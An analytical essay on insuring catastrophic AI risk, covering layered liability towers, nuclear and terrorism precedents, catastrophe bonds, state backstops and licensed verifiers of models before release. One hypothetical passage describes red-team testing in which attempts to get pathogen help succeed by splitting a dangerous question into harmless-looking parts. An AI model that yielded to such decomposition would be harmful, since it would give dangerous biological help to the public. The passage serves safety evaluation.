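Financial cover for an AI release could have five layers. The developer bears the first part of any loss, called its retention, and private insurers cover the next part. The third layer is a pool that all the frontier developers pay into, either in advance or after an accident. Investors can provide a fourth layer through catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a defined disaster happens. The state then pays some or all of what remains.

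### One tower, five losses

Suppose the tower has $0.5 billion of insurance, a $20 billion industry pool and a state that pays everything above that. This example omits the retention and the bonds to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Total loss | Insurers pay | Pool pays | State pays | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| $3 billion (the blackout) | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 | 0% |
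| $40 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $19.5 billion | 49% |
| $125 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $104.5 billion | 84% |
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $479.5 billion | 96% |

The $125 billion row is about what Hurricane Katrina cost, according to Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*.

In the blackout, all 1,500 claimants now receive their full awards instead of about half, and taxpayers pay nothing. In a $500 billion loss, the private layers cover only a small share, and the state is again effectively the sole guarantor.

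The tower also splits the incentive to prevent a disaster among its layers. The $100 million precaution that halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of the $500 billion loss cuts expected losses by $250 million. Of that, the insurers save $0.25 million, the pool $10 million and the state nearly $240 million. The insurers inspect the developer, but they have almost no financial reason to insist on this precaution.

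The developer may have less reason to take the precaution than it would without the tower. If the law limits its liability to the private layers, as nuclear law does, and five developers share the pool equally, its own share of the pool is $4 billion. The precaution then saves it $2 million in expected pool payments and at most $0.25 million in premiums. Without the tower, it would stand to lose its whole $20 billion, and the precaution would save it $10 million. A tower can therefore compensate victims better and still make the developer less careful, unless the state charges for its layer and charges less for a safer release.

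Without the limit on liability, the state pays much less after a mid-sized disaster. If the developer must spend its own $20 billion before the state pays anything, and its competitors provide the $20 billion pool, the state owes nothing on a $40 billion loss. On a $500 billion loss it still owes $459.5 billion, or 92%.

### The nuclear tower

Most proposals for an AI tower borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, the most the market offers. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors owe equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer totals $15 billion; the figure of about $13 billion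 in Trout and colleagues is out of date. A 5% surcharge can raise the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion.

The second layer is a retrospective assessment, so the owners pay only after an accident at one of their plants. The law limits what they pay each year to $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion in all, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. Utilities will probably still exist by then, but an AI pool that collected this slowly would be riskier because a developer may fail or merge before paying its last instalment. A government would need to lend the pool money or make developers post security in advance.

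The first layer of nuclear cover is cheap. The average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3% of the $500 million limit, whereas the insurers Trout consulted spoke of 6–10% for AI catastrophe cover. The gap is partly because insurers know less about AI risk, while nuclear insurers can base their premiums on decades of operating experience and inspections.

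Price-Anderson's one big test was the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In total they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. They had $140 million of cover available, so the accident never reached the second layer, and no American accident has since. The record shows that the first layer can pay quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of whether 95 reactor owners would hand over $15 billion.

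Victims have no guarantee of payment from the government, which Trout and colleagues describe as the third layer. Reactor owners owe nothing above the liability limit. Any further payment needs the approval of Congress, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. *Senate Report 109-99* says only that Congress will "thoroughly review" the accident and take the necessary action. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident at one American site, the Congressional Research Service puts the limit at $47.8 billion, so compensation for almost half of the victims' losses would depend on a vote in Congress.

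Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get an assured source of money at little cost to taxpayers, and Trout and colleagues add that the scheme has earned the government modest net revenue. That revenue is weak evidence that the fees were high enough, because any insurer of rare disasters makes money until one happens.

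Applying the rules for small nuclear reactors to AI could leave some dangerous models outside the industry pool. A reactor below 100 megawatts stays out of the pool. Its owner needs at most $74 million of private cover, and the federal government pays for damage above that, up to $560 million. This makes some sense for reactors, because a smaller one generally contains less radioactive material. A threshold based on computing power would be a poorer guide to danger, since a small model that specialises in biology might do more harm than a large general one. The small model's developer would pay nothing into the pool, and the state would still cover damage above its private insurance.

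All American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act covers those accidents separately. Insurers have started to write AI exclusions, but no similar scheme covers the losses they exclude.

It also helps that people can usually trace a radiation leak to a reactor. Reddy, a newsletter writer, objects that an AI model may contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps, which makes legal causation harder to prove. Reddy suggests transparency rules, so that investigators can reconstruct those steps, and legal presumptions in the victims' favour. Without something like this, victims could be unable to claim from the tower even if it had plenty of money.

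### Terrorism insurance

After insurers withdrew terrorism cover in 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers to offer the cover to their commercial customers, and the government shares the largest losses.

The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the terms for 2025. The government pays nothing until the industry's insured losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%. Neither has to pay for losses beyond an industry total of $100 billion in a year.

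Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums receives $1.2 billion of claims. It pays its $200 million deductible and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government pays the other $800 million.

The $100 billion cap is low for the worst attacks. In one scenario, insurers estimated losses of more than $240 billion from an attack on nuclear power plants (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Neither the insurers nor the government would have to pay for losses above the cap.

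Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's protection. If the industry's losses from an attack stay below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial policies. Policyholders in general pay the surcharge, including those whose insurers had been careful.

Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, looked for moral hazard in this free protection. Using data on hundreds of commercial firms, they found that insurers spread their risks much less widely in terrorism cover, where the government shares the losses, than in property cover, where it doesn't. An insurer that concentrates its customers in a few places will lose heavily if one of those places is hit, but it has less reason to worry when the government will pay 80% of the losses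 above its deductible.

The researchers rightly call this evidence tentative. Demand for terrorism cover may be more concentrated than demand for property cover, for instance because owners of famous buildings want it most. Still, the mechanism is a serious concern for AI, because a free backstop would encourage insurers to cover thousands of firms that all depend on the same model, creating the concentration that makes AI hard to insure.

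The programme seems to have done its main job of bringing private cover back, but its payment process is untested. Representative Mike Flood, who sponsored the House bill to renew the programme, says in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* that it has never had a claim. The programme expires in 2027. By late September 2026, both chambers had passed seven-year extensions but still disagreed over thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

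Expiry dates let Congress correct a bad bargain, but they suit AI poorly because a model whose weights are public will still be in use after the backstop expires. An AI law would have to specify whether models covered by the backstop stay covered after that date. Under Price-Anderson, a nuclear plant that has the protection keeps it for as long as it operates, even if Congress stops offering it to new plants.

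### Setting the cover for each launch

American rocket launches are the closest match to an AI release, because the regulator sets the required cover separately before each licensed launch. Under a scheme that Congress created in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the launch's "maximum probable loss", and the launch company must insure itself against outsiders' claims up to that amount, or show that it could pay them, with a ceiling of $500 million. The government promises to pay claims above the insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, if Congress votes the money. Beyond that, the company is liable again. The promise doesn't cover the company's own wilful misconduct, and Congress has made it only for limited periods.

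The calculation accounts for the rocket, its flight path, and the people and property below. A regulator could treat AI releases the same way. It might require $300 million of cover for a paid service with strong safeguards, and several times as much for the same model with published weights.

But the FAA's formula would not work for frontier AI without changes. The FAA treats a loss to outsiders as probable if its chance is at least 1 in 10 million. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster is 10,000 times that threshold, so the formula would set the requirement at $500 billion of cover, and the ceiling would then reduce it to $500 million. Every dangerous model would end up with the same requirement. To distinguish between them, the regulator would need a much higher ceiling, or a rule against releasing a model whose probable loss exceeds the tower's total cover.

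The estimate would also be far less reliable than one for a rocket launch. Engineers can calculate where debris will fall, and a launch is over quickly, whereas a model may stay in use for years while its users find new ways to misuse it. The regulator would have to revise the required cover as new evidence came in. It could do this for a paid service, but revisions would be of little use for weights that anyone can copy.

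### How much the developer should owe

The bottom layer of cover depends on the developer's liability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends limited, strict and exclusive liability for "critical AI occurrences", together with compulsory insurance. These occurrences are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the use of a biological or nuclear weapon, or damage to critical infrastructure.

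Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, even if another company built the product that failed. This reduces litigation and lets insurers know who will bear the loss. But it also gives a power company less reason to install proper safeguards when it connects a model to its control room. Trout and colleagues note that under such regimes the liable party can generally still try to recover money from others, for example under a contract, which would restore some of that reason.

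The limit on liability is the more controversial part. Trout argues that a developer's assets already limit its liability in practice, so a legal cap well above those assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would put more money at stake than now. Without any cap, he says, premiums would be prohibitive. He also thinks a cap much above, say, $200 billion would lead developers to do less but not to take more care.

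That last claim seems too strong. With liability capped at $200 billion, a developer only just breaks even on the $100 million precaution. It would turn down one that had the same effect but cost $150 million, even though that precaution would still be worthwhile for society. And for some models, less activity may be the right result.

Insurers don't offer even the $2 billion of cover that Trout later proposed, so under a high cap, most of the money would have to come from the layers above private insurance.

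### Making competitors pay

Industry pools can cover different kinds of losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance. In the April 2025 version, the pool absorbs recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the federal tier covers the tail risk. The nuclear pool, by contrast, pays only for accidents too big for private insurance.

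For a dangerous release, the nuclear order of layers is better than Stetler's. Stetler's arrangement would probably make everyday AI insurance more stable by smoothing out bad years. But a pool that spends its money on routine claims gives developers little reason to worry about a competitor's catastrophe, and it leaves taxpayers to pay next when one happens.

Friedman's proposal goes further than the nuclear scheme. Under "shared residual liability", if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, all the others would have to cover the excess. He takes the idea from the state guaranty associations that make American insurers pay a failed insurer's obligations. He doesn't cap the shared liability.

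In theory, this would fully correct the developers' incentives. In the $500 billion example, the responsible developer loses its $20 billion and its four competitors owe $120 billion each. The precaution saves the developer $10 million in expected losses and its competitors a combined $240 million. The total, $250 million, is the precaution's full value to society, so the competitors would gain by paying for it themselves.

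Friedman expects this to make developers watch one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in their models. He would add an explicit antitrust exemption if necessary. Congress would have to word it carefully, since competitors could also use meetings about safety to agree on higher prices or slower products.

The plan depends on the competitors' ability to pay. If each of the four also had only $20 billion, the industry would have $100 billion at stake, and the precaution would save it $50 million, half of what the precaution costs. A catastrophe might also drive customers and investors away from every developer just as the developers had to pay. Friedman's scheme still puts far more money at stake than a single developer's assets do, but a state layer is still needed.

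His method of dividing the bill also needs work. Each developer would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so, like a fee based on computing power alone, they would give a developer no credit for better safeguards unless the formula also included a verified measure of safety.

Developers may be less careful if competitors pay for their failures. To address this, Friedman mainly proposes an exhaustion threshold, under which the others pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. He worries, however, that this could destroy a firm close to a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and technology to a more reckless owner. Alternatives include a fixed dollar trigger or a decision by an official. If the others paid early, the responsible developer could receive the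 money as a loan and lose access to government grants.

Exhaustion seems the better default. Almost any frontier developer could claim to be near an important discovery, and an official with the power to save developers from bankruptcy would face heavy lobbying. Friedman also points out that the public already bears the cost when a developer is judgment-proof. Competitors are better placed than the public to do something about it.

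Sharing liability has little effect if courts rarely hold the first developer responsible, because its competitors then have little to fear. Trout notes the same limit on insurance in general, which works poorly for diffuse harms and for losses that nobody can trace to a responsible party.

### Money from investors

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how a developer could issue one. A separate company holds investors' money in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors each year for taking the risk. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the company releases some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose that amount.

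Because the money already exists when the disaster happens, victims don't have to pursue a bankrupt developer or wait six years for its competitors' instalments. The annual payment could also include a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety, so that safer developers would pay less.

This protection is expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They would charge the developer enough to cover that loss, plus four to six times as much for bearing a novel risk, for a total of 10–14% of the invested sum each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of about $350–500 million. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

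Those totals depend on what developers might be willing to pay, and nobody has yet tested whether investors would accept the terms. The assumed spending is modest for companies of this size. If each developer paid $100 million instead, the same arithmetic would give roughly $3.6–5 billion. Even $5 billion is only 1% of a $500 billion loss, so the bonds could add to the middle layers of cover but would not change the top layer.

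AI bonds are also less useful than hurricane bonds for spreading investors' risks. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares and the bonds to lose value at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That might work for hedge funds, but having to do it makes the bonds less appealing to everyone else.

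Another obstacle is choosing what triggers payment. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to resources above some level, allows fast payment but may not match the actual harm. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set amount, which avoids arguments over who was at fault but makes each developer less accountable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies the lack of a trigger measure as the main difference between AI bonds and the established market for natural disaster bonds.

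According to AI Frontiers, a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would be a warning that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. It might equally mean that investors distrusted the trigger or couldn't check the developer's safety. Trout and colleagues argue that the bonds can't replace audits, because someone still has to assess the developer before investors can price its bond. They also report that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

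### When the state should commit itself

Trout and colleagues want the government to decide its role before a catastrophe. They point to the attacks of September 2001, which cost about $150 billion in today's money, only $56 billion of it from lost lives and property. They attribute most of the total to a "fear factor" in consumers' behaviour and think insurers' sudden withdrawal made the economic damage worse, since airlines and builders could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements. In their worst case, an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output.

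That is a good reason for a backstop that helps insurers stay in the market after a disaster. It is a weaker reason for protecting developers from their own liability, and a law could create the backstop without giving developers that protection.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal layer modelled on Price-Anderson and introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and map which losses insurers exclude, then set the size of the backstop. Federal money would cover only losses that exceed the industry's own funds.

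The size of an AI tower remains an open question. CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with proposing roughly $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in the report by Trout and colleagues, the figures of $500 million and $13 billion describe the nuclear scheme, and they call the proportions of their own AI tower illustrative. The $20 billion pool in the example above is also just a round number used to show how a tower works.

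The backstop CSIS proposes would create moral hazard as soon as the government promised it, even if it never paid out. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that the backstop would cost nothing if the private market copes. A better argument for the backstop is that developers already expect a rescue, and an explicit promise at least lets the government set conditions and charge a fee.

Staging is also risky, because Congress could wait for better evidence until a catastrophe arrives. Data on ordinary incidents will accumulate quickly but will be of little use in estimating a $500 billion loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates a government backstop as the layer with the most capacity but the weakest near-term political prospects, because no large AI loss has yet forced a deal. A sensible compromise would be for Congress to pass the conditions, the fee and the definition of the trigger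 now, start with a small federal layer, and adjust its size as evidence comes in.

### What the state should ask in return

As with a single public guarantor, the most important condition is a fee that falls when the developer takes precautions. In the running example, the precaution would cut a fair fee for the state's layer by about $240 million, while the private layers gave the developer an incentive of only about $2 million to take it.

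The state could also make the industry pay a percentage of every loss in the top layer. Under Price-Anderson, the owners' exposure ends at a fixed amount, so they have no financial stake in whether an accident costs $20 billion or $200 billion. Under the terrorism programme, insurers still pay 20% of losses above their deductibles, up to the cap. For AI, 20% of the state's layer in a $500 billion disaster would be $96 billion, which might bankrupt the industry. A 5% share would be $24 billion and would raise the industry's saving from the precaution by about $12 million, which makes it useful alongside a fee but not enough to replace one.

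Trout and colleagues suggest that the government also demand security measures and transparency. In return, it could offer something besides money, such as summary scores from classified tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Private evaluators can't produce these scores, and insurers could use them to set premiums without seeing the classified information behind them.

A guarantor needs a way to penalise firms that break its conditions, and another part of Price-Anderson shows how this can work. The Department of Energy covers the full liability of the contractors who run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per incident, so they pay no damages to the public themselves. But the department can fine contractors for safety violations, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges for knowingly and wilfully breaking the rules. An AI guarantor could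 use similar penalties against a developer that hid a failed test or removed a promised safeguard, even before anyone was hurt.

The state could also require insurers to estimate what AI catastrophes would cost. Carpenter and colleagues propose copying an exercise from the terrorism programme, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail each year and insurers calculate their losses and the government's share. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware takes down a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run.

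Testing insurers against a hypothetical AI disaster would be cheap and probably worthwhile even without a state backstop. The test would show how large a pool needs to be and which insurers depend too heavily on one model. It would not show how likely the disaster is, so officials could use it to help decide where each layer should start, but not what to charge.

### Who declares a catastrophe

The state's layer pays only when someone decides that the trigger has been met. In the terrorism programme, the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The House bill would require the Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider an event, and would allow it to announce that it isn't considering one, so insurers and victims would at least know whether a decision was coming.

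A definition based on terrorism would exclude too many AI losses. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues in a comment to the Treasury that terrorist attacks are probably a fraction of the cyber risk that companies want to insure, and proposes a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses. The same problem would arise if a faulty model accidentally shut down a power grid, because the Secretary could not certify the accident as an act of terrorism even if it caused the same damage as one.

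CSIS uses the case of the drug company Merck to show how a vague trigger can lead to a long dispute. Merck's insurers refused to cover its losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, was settled in January 2024, the day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear it. CSIS wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies them.

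Even with a fixed loss threshold, somebody must decide which losses the model caused. After a blackout, that might mean separating damage caused by the model's error from damage caused by old equipment or a slow repair crew. If outsiders had altered the model after its weights were published, the certifier would also have to decide whether it was still the developer's model.

The Treasury Secretary would be an awkward choice to certify a catastrophe, because certification would commit the Treasury to pay for it. The administration might also want to protect a developer that supplies its army. Giving the decision to a separate technical body, with a deadline and a right of appeal to the courts, would reduce both conflicts of interest. That body would need access to the developer's logs from the first day, since the developer has a strong incentive to dispute the cause.

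Victims shouldn't have to wait for a final ruling on liability before they receive any money. AI Frontiers suggests moving a bond's money into escrow after a measurable technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability. On a provisional finding, the state could also pay living expenses immediately, as adjusters did at Three Mile Island. For larger sums, Price-Anderson has a useful rule that keeps the first people to sue from emptying the pool. Once payments would exceed 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among the victims.

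## Certifying a model before release

A state that charges for its guarantee and an insurer that sets a premium both need to know how dangerous a model is before its release. Neither can rely on the developer's word alone, so someone independent has to examine the model and sign an attestation, a statement that identifies the model, the tests it went through and the results.

### What a useful certificate states

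A certificate that just called a model "safe" would be useless, because nobody could tell which version, which danger or which kind of use it covered. Take the developer from the opening example, whose model could help an amateur make a pathogen. A certificate that an insurer or official could rely on might look like this, with invented details:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 4.1, identified by a fingerprint of its weights, with the filters in use on 1 March |
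| Tests | 600 attempts by biologists to get help in making a pathogen |
| Access | The paid service, a copy with the safeguards switched off, and the developer's logs |
| Result | Expert-level help with the safeguards off; no successful attempt with them on |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; versions that customers have trained further |
| Valid | For the paid service only, until 1 September |
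| Void if | The developer changes the weights or filters, lets customers train the model further, or publishes the weights |

A model's fingerprint is a short code computed from its weights, and it changes if any weight changes. It identifies the file the testers examined, but proving that customers are using the same file requires special hardware.

The access entry matters because testers who can only use the paid service learn how well the safeguards hold, but not what happens when they fail. If the weights are published, testing the copy without safeguards matters more, because users can remove most safeguards themselves.

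The test result should include how many times testers tried to get dangerous help from the model. If all 600 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 1,000 people a year each tried once, five might succeed. Whether that risk is acceptable is a separate decision, and the certificate should name whoever made it.

Even a detailed certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In June 2026, commenting on OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits, says in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that as models become more capable, it is getting harder to understand why they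 act as they do. The "not tested" entry may therefore be the most informative part of the certificate.

### From request to re-examination

A developer planning a March launch asks a verifier in January to examine its model. They agree on the tests, and the verifier checks that none of its own staff owns shares in the developer. The verifier's testers then get access to the model and a list of the developer's employees they can question.

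In the first round, three of 600 attempts get past the safeguards, all by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The verifier recommends a filter that reads whole conversations instead of single messages. After the developer installs it, the verifier tests again with new attacks, because the developer built the filter to stop the old ones. Every new attempt fails, so the verifier signs the certificate and the developer launches the model.

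In May the developer wants to let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. This can weaken safeguards, so the certificate doesn't cover the new feature until the verifier has tested it. In June an outsider publishes a trick that defeats the filter. The model is the same, but the evidence for its safety has changed, so the verifier has to re-examine the model or withdraw the certificate.

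In July the developer decides to publish the weights. The filter runs on the developer's own computers, so anyone who downloads the weights can use the model without it. The earlier result of no successful attempts is therefore irrelevant, and certification now depends on the result with the safeguards off. The model has to be re-examined before the weights are published, because the developer can't take them back.

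If every small update voided a certificate, testers would be retesting models constantly. Weil suggests a workable rule for insurance policies, under which a new frontier training run, publication of the model's weights, or abilities beyond those already evaluated would require a new assessment. Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy.

### Why license private verifiers

A government could do all this itself. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" instead. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, license private regulators to achieve it, and require every developer to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that fell short.

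The policy analyst Dean Ball argues for a similar system, which he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. According to Weil, the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Supporters of certification argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that any rule legislators write will soon be out of date. Fathom (2026) proposes competing verifiers who can improve their methods as the science changes and who are accountable for real-world results.

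It is hard to judge verifiers by their results when the result that matters is a rare catastrophe. Suppose officials will tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per release, and a verifier approves ten releases a year. A verifier that meets this standard has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. One that approves models ten times as dangerous still has about a 37% chance of doing so. Officials would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods and by smaller incidents, which requires much of the technical expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

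### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal version is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It creates three tiers of developer, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Threshold | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publishes its own report on each new model |
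| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Hires an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Retains a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. The IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally. A small developer that published dangerous weights would face neither check.

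A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to submit their testing methods, their staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology, and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if, for example, an IVO's methods became obsolete or the models it had verified were inadequately protected. An IVO could keep its licence despite inadequate protections if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

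The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are more specific for the annual auditor than for the IVO. The auditor and developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the findings. For IVOs, the bill leaves the details to regulations due within 180 days of enactment.

An IVO sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report must describe the methods, any limits on access, the weaknesses found and the recommended corrections. The bill does not expressly require the report to identify the exact version of each model, so regulators should add that requirement. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. If new information or a changed model undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must send a supplementary report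 within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

These reports are due on fixed dates rather than timed to the developer's releases, so a developer could receive a good report in January and release a much more capable model in February without waiting for another. The bill also leaves later regulations to settle when a developer must make the recommended corrections. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push for corrections sooner than that.

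The standard for passing is also weak. Safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the running example, the $100 million precaution halves an expected loss of $500 million. If the model's benefits were worth $10 billion, it would pass with or without the precaution. A better standard would also require every precaution that is worth more than it costs. Without that requirement, the IVO would spend much of its effort estimating benefits, and the developer will have many optimistic estimates to offer.

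The bill could also take a long time to have any effect. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, and the bill sets no deadline for issuing that licence. Even if the Under Secretary issued it on the day the rules were due, the first report might not arrive until early 2029. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the office only through one line in its definitions.

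On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions to the bill that would create a proper Office of AI Security, expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the sponsors still had not released the full text ten days later. The current Congress ends in early January, so they will probably have to reintroduce the bill. It would then compete with a testing and auditing bill that Representative Ted Lieu is drafting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

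### What a pass earns

Other designs differ in who authorises the examiner, who chooses it, and what the developer gets for passing.

| Measure | Who authorises the examiner | Who seeks the examination | What a pass earns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Developer, by law | Compliance, but no liability shield | House bill under revision |
| Connecticut pilot | State consumer protection department | Company, voluntarily | Weight as evidence in civil cases | Law; pilot starts July 2027 |
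| Ohio House Bill 628 | State attorney general | Company, voluntarily | A presumption against liability | Not enacted; in committee in August |
| California SB 813 | State attorney general | Developer, voluntarily | A shield from liability | Failed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Developer, by law | Compliance | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| June 2026 executive order | Government does the review | Developer, voluntarily | No legal approval or protection | Voluntary scheme |
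| AIUC-1 | Private standard | Company that wants the insurance | Eligibility for cover | Operating |

Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and the law requires an evaluation of the pilot, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026). CSIS says the state will set the outcomes and the IVOs will devise the technical criteria. The IVOs will verify particular uses of AI, so the pilot may provide more information about everyday products than about frontier releases. A pass counts only as evidence, so a court can still find that a verified company was careless.

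Ohio's bill would go further by creating a rebuttable presumption against liability for injuries and property damage caused by a verified system, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. CSIS says a victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or hid risks after verification. An honest but careless developer would therefore usually not be liable.

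This could weaken the incentive to take further precautions. In the running example, the precaution saves the developer about $10 million in expected losses if courts always hold the developer liable. If the presumption defeated nine claims out of ten, the saving would be $1 million. The developer would also need less insurance, although the model would be just as dangerous. Weil makes the same objection to California's SB 813, which would have given developers good reason to earn its liability shield but little reason to do more than it required.

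Supporters can answer that a voluntary scheme has to offer something, and that a shield may attract developers who would otherwise avoid outside scrutiny. This is a fair argument for ordinary harms, where the verifier knows which precautions to demand. For a catastrophic release, nobody knows the right precautions well enough to excuse the developer from looking for better ones, so Connecticut's smaller reward is safer.

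Ohio's bill had two committee hearings in March, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. Hadfield and a representative of Fathom testified at the second. The bill belongs to the 2025–26 session, so it will lapse at the end of the year unless legislators pass it first.

Illinois makes audits compulsory, but CSIS says the state does not license auditors, set standards for their independence, or attach any legal consequence to their findings. A developer could therefore comply by choosing a friendly auditor and filing the paperwork. Broadband Breakfast describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits, though CSIS says New York also requires third-party audits. The Illinois requirement may not survive. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would block new state obligations on auditing, and a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's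 office names the Illinois law as one of the Act's targets. Trahan's revisions would let stronger state laws stand.

Federal review under the June executive order remains voluntary, and a developer needs no approval to release a model. The Associated Press reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary too, so even the developer with the most to hide can refuse or stop cooperating.

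AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, is the only one of these designs that backs its certificate directly with money. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, insures only customers certified against the standard. Third parties re-evaluate those customers every quarter, according to CSIS. The voice company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

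Quarterly testing is more frequent than the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly minimum for IVO reports. The insurer loses money if it relies on a bad certificate, but it also needs customers, and its policies are limited to about $50 million. The standard is for deployed agents, so passing it is poor evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

### The rating-agency problem

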